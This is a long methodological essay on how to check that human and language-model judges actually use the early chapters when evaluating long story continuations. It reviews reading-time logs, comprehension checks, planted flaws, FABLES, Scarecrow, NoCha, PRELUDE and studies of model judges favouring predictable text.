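To test whether a story is consistent over many pages, researchers need judges who know the whole story. Paying more for longer texts is not enough on its own, because workers who skip the reading also collect the larger fee. Researchers can check that workers read, hire people who have already read the text, or ask questions that require less reading. They have tried all three, mostly on texts far shorter than a novel.

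### Clocks and timers

Logging the time between a worker's submissions takes almost no effort and identifies people who cannot have read the text, but choosing the cut-off is harder. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), a study of machine-written stories of 350 to 450 words, flagged anyone who finished its survey in under two minutes. The researchers then reviewed these responses by hand and kept them, concluding that they came from fast readers. An average reader needs 92 seconds for even one 400-word story, which leaves less than half a minute for 11 ratings. Someone who read only the opening and gave varied, sensible ratings might also have passed the review.

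A strict minimum reading time would have excluded the professional reader in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, whose median was 108 seconds per pair. That study also plotted each annotator's times in the order they worked. Such a plot can show that annotators sped up as they got tired, but not that they skimmed from the start.

Time logs also let researchers check whether fast judges choose differently. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges picked which of two documents seemed human-written. The fastest quarter of responses, all under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly between two groups of documents, while slower judges chose one group more often. The fast answers may have been mostly guesses, though slow judges may also differ from fast ones in other ways.

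Workers can defeat a time log by leaving the page open, and a timer that locks the answer buttons has the same weakness. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of the explanations AI models give for their answers about images, used such a timer. It locked the buttons for the time needed to read the explanation at 238 words a minute, plus ten seconds. For a 5,000-word story context, the lock would last about 21 minutes. Workers could not finish sooner by skipping the text, but they could do another task in a second window while they waited.

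Researchers get more information if they show the text in segments and ask readers to rate each one before opening the next. This stops people from jumping to the end, and timing each segment would show where someone began to rush. Li and colleagues used this method in one part of their study of suspense and humour, collecting 6,190 ratings in about 51 hours, or one every 30 seconds. A worker can still click the same number for every segment, and the repeated question may make people read differently from how they normally would.

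### Questions, planted stories and summaries

Questions about early chapters test what a worker remembers. Suppose there are three questions with four options each, and careful readers get each one right 90% of the time.

| Pass mark | Guessers who pass | Careful readers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Three out of three | 1.6% | 73% |
| Two out of three | 16% | 97% |

The strict pass mark excludes more than a quarter of the careful readers. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, one researcher warns that even people who are trying hard have lapses of attention, and that a lapse does not mean their data are poor.

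If researchers ask about the ring in the coat hem before a judge chooses between the scissors and the cheaper train, they remind the judge of the detail they are testing. If they ask afterwards with the story still on the screen, the judge can search for the answer. It is safer to remove the story after the choice and then ask about other details from the same chapters. Researchers could also pay a bonus for correct answers. *Believing without Seeing* added ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten for each wrong one. This would not work for the choice of continuation, because that has no right answer.

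Chatbots can also answer such questions. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which three chatbots outperformed people on nearly all of a survey's measures. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably machine-written, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which outside researchers cannot test. If the figures are right, ordinary inattention is a bigger problem on most platforms than chatbots are.

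Another check is to plant a spoiled story. *SRS-Stories* (2025), a study of stories for language learners, gave each annotator eleven stories, one of which the researchers had spoiled by shuffling its paragraphs, adding obvious grammar mistakes and leaving out the vocabulary learners were supposed to practise. They rejected annotators who rated it above the midpoint on these criteria. However, a worker who notices bad grammar in the first line may mark the story down for everything, including the order of paragraphs they never read. To test whether workers remember what happened earlier, researchers could keep the prose free of errors and bring back a character who died in an early chapter. The contradiction has to be this obvious because even attentive readers miss many small ones.

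A required summary is harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer, but a chatbot can easily write it. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 31 of the 44 researchers who had noticed machine-written answers had taken precautions. Of these, 21 had warned workers, 19 had used attention checks and 10 had disabled copying and pasting. These figures don't show how well the precautions work, because they leave out researchers who noticed no such answers. A warning may even give workers the idea of using a chatbot. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not asked them to avoid it. A worker can also write a plausible summary from the first and last pages, so asking for a summary of one early chapter is better.

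### Readers who already know the book

STORIUM's players knew the context because they had helped write it. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had read the books for pleasure to find out how accurately language models summarise whole books. The models had probably seen famous novels, and summaries of them, in training, so the researchers asked freelancers on Upwork which new books they had read. They bought 26 books that 14 of these readers had listed, nearly all of them novels from 2023 or 2024.

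Five models summarised the books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, for example, that a character stays at a particular bed and breakfast. For each claim, a reader decided whether the book supported it fully, partly or not at all, or whether it was impossible to tell. Readers explained their answers and quoted evidence from the book, which they could search.

A second reader checked 115 claims from two of the books and agreed with the first 91% of the time (kappa 0.62). The researchers also compared the first and last summaries that readers had checked for five books, and all 46 claims that appeared in both had received the same label. Readers rarely agree this closely about which story they prefer, but preferences, unlike most factual claims, have no right answer. The researchers could not use a second reader for every book, partly because it is hard to find two people who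 have read the same new novel.

Readers earned $200 per book for about 11 hours' work, and the whole dataset cost $5,200. The average book had about 121,000 tokens, or perhaps 91,000 words, which would take six hours to read. Hiring people who had already read the book therefore saved about a third of the paid time. It also removed the incentive to skim, because they weren't paid to read.

But Kim and colleagues relied on the readers' word that they had read the books. Requiring quotations makes it harder to fake having read a book, but someone who hadn't could still search for a character's name and copy a nearby sentence. Quotations also work poorly for broad claims. One reader complained that for such a claim "I could recite the entire book."

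Asking about single claims also helps because even close readers can miss contradictions. Readers in Singer and colleagues' study overlooked many contradictions that they could identify when asked directly.

This method is hard to apply to a choice between continuations, because people who have finished a novel know what happens next and would recognise the original. An evaluation could instead recruit people who have read the first book of a series but not the second, and ask them to compare the second book's opening chapter with a generated one. But their memories of the first book may have faded, and they probably like the author's style, since they finished it.

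Alternatively, readers could check the earlier events that each continuation depends on. The scissors sentence depends on the woman having hidden something in her coat, which a reader of the early chapters can confirm. Researchers should count the confirmed events as well as the false ones, because otherwise a continuation that depends on no earlier events would get a perfect score.

### Marking errors in the text

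*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) also replaces an overall verdict with smaller questions. In its method, Scarecrow, workers see the first sentence of a news article and a paragraph that continues it, written by a journalist or a model. They highlight each problem they find, assign it one of ten types, such as redundancy or self-contradiction, rate its severity and explain it. Because workers have to mark specific passages, researchers can see which parts of the text they noticed.

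The researchers paid each Mechanical Turk worker $40 to complete a training course with a test, and admitted those who scored at least 90 out of 100. They then paid $3.50 for each paragraph a worker annotated. Most of the problems workers marked were real, but each worker missed many, so ten workers annotated every paragraph. At $35 a paragraph, annotating the 1,300 paragraphs cost about $45,000, not counting the training.

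To measure how much one worker missed, Dou and colleagues compared each person's highlights with the combined highlights of the other nine.

| Type of problem | Share of one worker's highlights that others also marked | Share of others' highlights that one worker also marked |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 88% | 35% |
| Unrelated to or contradicting the opening sentence | 88% | 31% |
| Self-contradiction | 51% | 9% |

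The last column makes workers look worse than they were, because the combined highlights include many that only one of the nine workers made. But even within a single paragraph, they agreed much less about self-contradictions than about redundancy. The researchers limited the text to one paragraph partly because judging several is difficult for crowd workers, and left longer stories to future work.

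Counting errors does not remove the advantage of predictable text either. When GPT-3 always chose the most probable next word, with a penalty for repeating words, workers marked about as few errors as in human writing. They marked human text most often for technical jargon and for claims they would have to look up. The researchers count these as obstacles for the reader, not errors. But a worker who has forgotten the ring might mark the scissors as incoherent, which does count as an error.

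In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 Prolific workers mark errors in one-line hotel advertisements by checking them against the hotel's full description. One of the two attention checks advertised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed both checks, although passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour.

Experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. False alarms were more common with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in the description marked it as wrong, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. In a story evaluation, workers with the same habit would mark down any continuation that refers to an early chapter. The researchers concluded that crowd workers are unsuited to tasks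 with longer texts and potentially subjective judgments. Scarecrow's better results may be due to its worker training, its shorter texts or both.

### Rating one piece at a time

*POLARIS* tried out four freelancers as judges for its separate ratings and kept two, based on practice pieces and the quality of their written feedback. Each rated 60 pieces, one in 9.3 hours and the other in 17. The study cost $750, including $100 for the two freelancers it did not keep.

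The results were imprecise because there were so few pieces. Against a larger model, the new model won 35% of comparisons, lost 32.5% and tied 32.5%, where a judge had given both pieces the same score. Counting each tie as half a win gives it a win rate of 51.2%, with a 95% interval of 41% to 61%. Although the two judges took several minutes over each piece, their scores differed by an average of 1.13 points on the five-point scale, and one ghost story received a 4 from one judge and a 1 from the other.

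Rating complete stories one at a time, instead of comparing two, halves the reading before each judgment. It saves much less when the judge has to read a long context first. With a 5,000-word context and 500-word continuations, a judge reads 5,500 words to rate one continuation and 6,000 to compare two. If a different judge rates each continuation, the two judges read 11,000 words in total. Summarizing the context, as in Gurung and Lapata's study, saves more reading but omits the small details that many back-references depend on.

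Separate ratings also lose the benefit of side-by-side rating, which made workers less generous to GPT-2's stories. For continuations of long stories, direct comparison is usually better.

### The original as an anchor

A judge who has forgotten the early chapters may reject the original continuation because it looks odd. Researchers can prevent this by showing the original as a reference and asking which of two generated continuations is closer to it.

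Li and colleagues used this format to compare levels of suspense and humour. In one story, a blue whale insults a puffer fish and then says he likes him. In the human-written continuation, the whale demands the fish's spikes and threatens to kill him. Participants chose between two others. In one, a hungry shark circles the pair, and in the other, the puffer fish wonders whether the whale means it.

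The study used 120 pairs of continuations. Five people judged each pair in one order and five in the other, for a total of 1,200 judgments. The judging took about 72 hours at $35 an hour, or $2.11 per judgment. Each group of five split three to two in 31% of cases, compared with the 62.5% expected by chance. But the researchers had chosen pairs for which a model predicted a large difference, so people would probably agree less on ordinary pairs.

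An anchor does not ensure that judges read the context, and may make reading it less necessary. Suppose the anchor is the author's sentence about the scissors. A judge who has not read about the ring can still pick the generated continuation that mentions scissors. A continuation in which the woman offers the clerk her father's watch, also from an early chapter, might be just as good but would probably not be chosen. The format can show which generator comes closer to the author, but not whether readers would prefer a generated continuation to the original.

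### The same pair with and without the early context

None of these methods directly shows whether the judges' choices depended on the early part of the story. Any study can test this by adding a control group that reads only the last page of the context, which is a version of the two-group experiment described earlier. If the two groups choose alike, the judges who had the full context probably didn't use its early part.

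The number of judgments each group needs depends on how far preferences are likely to move. Suppose judges choose the original 50% of the time without the early context and 60% of the time with it. A standard formula gives the number per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This gives n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 384.2, so each group needs 385 judgments. The earlier figure of about 390 comes from a slightly more cautious version of the formula. Testing a single group's 60% against a fixed 50% takes about 200 judgments, because only one of the two rates is uncertain.

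The table gives the requirements for other shifts. The costs are based on a 5,000-word context, a last page of 300 words, two 500-word continuations and pay of $15 an hour. At 260 words a minute, a judgment costs $5.77 with the full context and $1.25 with only the last page.

| Choose the original, without and with early context | Judgments per group | Cost of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,561 | $11,000 |
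| 50% and 60% | 385 | $2,700 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | $640 |

A study that already has 385 judgments from people with the full context could add the control for about $480.

Skimming makes the shift harder to detect. If 42% of the judgments with the full context came from people who skimmed and chose as the control group did, the 60% would fall to 55.8%. Each group would then need about 1,160 judgments to detect the shift.

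These numbers hold only if the judgments are independent. If a few people supply most of them, their personal tastes could create a difference between the groups or hide one. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving every judge the full context for half of the stories and only the last page for the others. No judge should see the same pair twice.

If preferences do not change on average, the judges may still have read everything. Perhaps neither continuation depends on the early chapters, or perhaps those chapters favour the original in some pairs and the generated continuation in others. Researchers can examine each pair separately and use the log-probability measure described earlier to select pairs in which the early chapters raise the log-probability of one continuation much more than that of the other.

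Evaluators can also include a few pairs in which the early context should determine the choice. Suppose one continuation brings back a character who died in chapter two, and nothing on the last page reveals the death. Judges without the early context reject this continuation 50% of the time, and people known to have read closely reject it 90% of the time. If judges with the full context reject it 66% of the time, they are 16 points above the judges without it, out of a possible 40. About 40% of their judgments therefore came from people who used the context, assuming the rest chose as the judges without it did.

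Judges who see only the last page know that they have missed most of the story, which may make them more forgiving of anything odd. A stricter control would remove only the scene in which the woman sews the ring into her coat. Both groups would then read almost the same amount, so neither tiredness nor an obvious gap could explain a difference between them. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% would cost about $4,400, because both groups would have to read the long context.

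## Can language models judge long stories instead?

Many language models can process a whole novel at once. A model used to rate or compare texts in place of a person does not get tired or earn more by finishing sooner. However, the early chapters may not affect its judgment even when they are in its input, and even if they do, it may still favour predictable text.

### Do models use the early chapters?

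Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) tested how well models understand whole books in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. Their benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, mostly recent novels that models were unlikely to know from training. People who had read the books wrote the pairs, each made up of a true claim and a nearly identical false one. An example on the NoCha website is about whether a character in *The Tainted Cup* can work out what kind of portal a key opens. She can't, because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning. A judge needs the same kind of knowledge to appreciate a story's references to its earlier events.

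Each model received the whole book and one claim at a time. It got credit for a pair only if it labelled both claims correctly, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o did best with 55.8%, and no model with downloadable weights beat guessing. For six of the books, other readers checked 152 claims and agreed with 97.4% of the labels. That figure is for single claims, not pairs, but GPT-4o labelled at most 78% of single claims correctly, even assuming it got one claim right in every pair it failed.

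The researchers also gave GPT-4o only excerpts that shared words with the claim, which resembles making it skim. The table covers about 350 pairs.

| What GPT-4o received | Approximate length | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 1,400 words | 28.9% |
| 25 excerpts | 7,100 words | 46.5% |
| 50 excerpts | 14,300 words | 51.0% |
| The whole book | Up to about 100,000 words | 58.2% |

GPT-4o scored only seven points higher with the whole book than with 50 excerpts. Either few claims depended on the rest of the text, or GPT-4o made little use of it. A smaller analysis, of a sample of 121 pairs, favours the second explanation. Readers judged that 47.9% of these pairs required reasoning over the whole book. The commercial models averaged 41.6% on those pairs, compared with 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle.

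These scores are now out of date. A year later, *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reported that models had "largely conquered" the public part of NoCha. But that part covers classic novels, which models have probably seen in training, so a high score does not show that a model used the text it was given.

Yu and colleagues designed a test that is harder to pass from memory. Two models invented 795 pieces of backstory for characters in 13 books, and annotators who knew the books well decided whether each was consistent with the story. In 88% of cases, the answer depended on more than one part of the book. On a sample of 100, other readers who knew the books were right 82% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68.7%. When the researchers counted only correct answers with sound reasoning, readers scored 79%, and the best AI system checked this way scored 51%.

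Each model in this comparison had either no text from the book or about 20,000 tokens of excerpts, so the results do not show how well a model would do with the full text. With excerpts, most models recognised more of the contradictions, but they also tended to reject consistent backstories over minor or debatable details. A model that did this when judging stories might mark down an original continuation for an oddity that a close reader would accept.

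Both tests also point the model to the claim it has to check, as does Fiction.liveBench, which has 36 questions about 30 stories from an online fiction site, according to the research group Epoch AI. A judge comparing two continuations has to notice a contradiction or a reference to something earlier in the story without being pointed to it, and this may be as hard for a model as it was for Singer and colleagues' readers.

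### Two model judges and a 100-page story

In *From Personas to Plot*, Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026) used model judges to evaluate stories far longer than those in most human evaluations. Their generator, Magnet, uses separate models to propose each character's actions, criticise those actions and write the prose, and it keeps a running record of facts about the story. They compared Magnet with three other generators. Each of the four wrote five stories of about 20 pages (10,000 to 15,000 words) and five of about 100 pages (50,000 to 60,000 words).

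The judges were two small commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They listed problems in the whole story, in five random sections and in five random sentences, and scored each level out of 100. Magnet's stories had the fewest problems at both lengths, averaging 84 and 86 problems, while every other generator averaged more than 100. Magnet also had the highest combined scores.

The results for the whole story, which depend most on distant text, are less clear. At 100 pages, the judges gave Magnet's stories a whole-story score of 80.0, lower than the scores for a single model working alone (81.5) and a rival system called StoryBox (86.2). Magnet's lead in the combined score therefore came from its scores for sections and sentences.

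The number of problems the judges listed for a whole story hardly changed with its length. StoryBox averaged 28.9 problems at 20 pages and 28.8 at 100, and Magnet averaged 16.5 and 14.2. The long stories may have had no more problems than the short ones, or the judges may have listed about the same number however much text they received. In the second case, the counts would be a poor measure of consistency over 100 pages.

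Ho and colleagues checked a sample of the judgments by hand, without knowing which generator had written the story or which judge had assessed it. After reading the relevant part of each story, they agreed with 268 of 320 listed problems (84%) and 80 of 96 scores (83%). Most of the listed problems were justified, but this check can't show whether the judges, like the Scarecrow annotators, missed many others. Researchers could test this by planting contradictions in a long story and counting how many the model judge reports.

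### Do model judges favour predictable text?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model judges with people on pairs of chatbot answers. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, to measure how predictable each answer was to the judge. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people chose each answer. Most of the models they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and for most it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer.

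This could explain why some judges overrate their own writing, which is usually easy for them to predict. GPT-4 had the strongest bias. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers could not test the explanation on GPT-4 because they could not calculate its perplexity.

Predictability probably doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own answers with other models' answers of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable answers, the judges still favoured their own on coding tasks, with a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no self-preference. On health questions the ratio was only 1.03.

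In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found a pattern in short stories similar to the one in chatbot answers. They took 100 human stories from WritingPrompts and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 100 more. A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and 115 volunteers rated the stories on 11 qualities. The table gives average ratings out of five for some of these qualities, first for the human stories and then for the generated ones.

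| Quality | Volunteers | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 / 3.27 | 4.90 / 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 / 3.07 | 4.77 / 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 / 3.50 | 4.42 / 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 / 3.54 | 4.86 / 5.00 |

The volunteers saw a significant difference only in authenticity and elaboration, and rated the generated stories higher on both. Llama rated the generated stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities and gave every generated story full marks for creativity. It may have favoured a style that many models share, but it was not favouring its own work, since it had written none of the stories.

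Llama rated more predictable stories higher on every quality, even originality and surprise. Part of this could reflect its preference for generated stories, but the pattern was similar among the human stories alone. The volunteers also tended to rate more predictable stories higher on almost every quality, but only weakly. For human stories, Llama's ratings of surprise had almost no relation to the volunteers' (a rank correlation of 0.01).

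The study's design may exaggerate the gap between Llama and the volunteers. The volunteers, nearly all native Italian speakers, could read the stories in English or Italian, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. Those who chose Italian therefore read a model's wording in both the human and the generated stories, which could have made the two seem more alike. The human and generated stories also came from different prompts. The researchers tested only one model as a judge, and newer models may behave differently.

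### Does training make the bias stronger?

The training that makes models write more predictably might also make them more likely to choose predictable writing when they judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, the same two model families whose stories had become more predictable. At every stage of training, they had the model from one family compare 200 pairs of stories written by the other. They averaged the probability it gave to each choice over both orders of presentation, then estimated how much this probability rose with a story's predictability, adjusting for length.

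Every trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point when the question was which story was better. The estimates are imprecise because there were only ten story prompts. The 95% upper bounds on the growth were 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

These results are consistent with those of Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished judges with people. A model could already prefer predictable text before this training begins. OLMo-2's base model leaned about two points towards the more predictable story in an average pair, although Zephyr's did not. Zhang and colleagues estimated a typicality weight of 0.57 from human ratings of chatbot answers, which would give a lean of about six points for the same difference in predictability. If that weight applied to stories, hurried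 people could be more biased than this judge.

Nik Khah and Bahreini first checked whether each model could judge at all by asking it to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every model passed when asked which was "better". When asked which was "more creative", both base models passed but every trained model failed, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Such a failure would be easy to miss in an ordinary evaluation because the model still answers confidently.

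None of the judges could reliably tell a story written for a given prompt from one written for a different prompt. They chose correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. A judge that can't match a very short story to a one-line prompt is unlikely to notice how a continuation depends on an early chapter. The result for predictability therefore concerns taste in short, self-contained stories. The models in both families were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and some of the stories stopped in mid-sentence.

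Each pair also contained stories from two stages of training, so a preference for predictable text was hard to separate from a preference for stories from the later stage. The researchers tried to fix this by producing more and less predictable stories with a single model, but some of the less predictable ones contradicted themselves. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. Without knowing which story was which, the researchers preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs. A judge that made the same choices might simply have recognised better writing. To test for bias towards predictable text, researchers need surprising stories that also make sense, such as good human ones.

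### Which readers should a model judge agree with?

Developers often use reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences, to choose between stories or train a generator. *StoryAlign* tested reward models and general-purpose models on 1,133 sets of four stories, with one story in each set labelled as preferred. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, chose the preferred story 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Several reward models did worse than guessing. GPT-4o was more accurate when the preferred story differed mainly in fluency (73.3%) than when it differed mainly in coherence (63.4%).

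These scores only partly measure agreement with people. Four other models first ranked the generated stories in each set. If the models broadly agreed, their majority vote decided the label and people verified it. People ranked the stories only when the models strongly disagreed. A hurried checker may accept the models' label, so a judge could score well by ranking stories as the four models do.

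The judges did worse when the preferred story was human-written. The researchers took this as a sign of bias towards generated text. But the human-written stories came from WritingPrompts, and volunteers in Tutone and colleagues' study rated stories from that source no higher than recent models' stories. Many readers may therefore agree with some of the choices that were counted as mistakes.

The researchers also trained their own reward model, which scored 75.0%, and tested it against rankings people made without help from models. For each of about 100 premises, annotators ranked 16 generated stories, and each reward model picked the one it rated highest. The new model's pick ranked below a rival's in fewer than 30% of cases. This is better evidence, but the annotators had to rank about 1,600 stories. If they skimmed, the test favours a reward model that makes the same mistakes they did.

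The invented judges from the section on skimmed evaluations show how serious this circularity can be. Skimmers make 70% of the judgments and usually choose the smoother continuation, which is the original in 31% of pairs. Close readers have an 80% chance of choosing the original in any pair. The table compares two imaginary model judges with these readers.

| Model judge | Agreement with skimmers | Agreement with close readers | Agreement with all judgments |
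|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the smoother continuation | 90% | 39% | 75% |
| Always chooses the original | 35% | 80% | 48% |

A researcher who validated the two judges against all the ratings would find that the first agreed with people 75% of the time and the second agreed no more often than chance. The researcher would therefore adopt the first, even though the second always makes the choice that most close readers would make.

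Methods for measuring bias can have the same problem. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers highly because they are better. It therefore compares the judge's scores with "gold" judgments, which stand in for the answers' true quality. Wataoka and colleagues used people's votes for a similar purpose. But if the people who supply these judgments favour predictable text, a model judge that copies their bias exactly will appear unbiased.

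Validating a judge against close readers would avoid this, but researchers would still have to decide whose taste to match, because lay readers and experts often disagree. Researchers can also run the last-page control on a model judge, which costs little and requires no human ratings. The model can judge the same pair with and without the early chapters because its first answer does not carry over to the second run.

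This control only works if the model does not already know the story. Gemini 2.5 Pro got its 68.7% on the *PRELUDE* test without being shown any of the books. If the novel is famous, a model judge might recognise the author's continuation from the last page alone.
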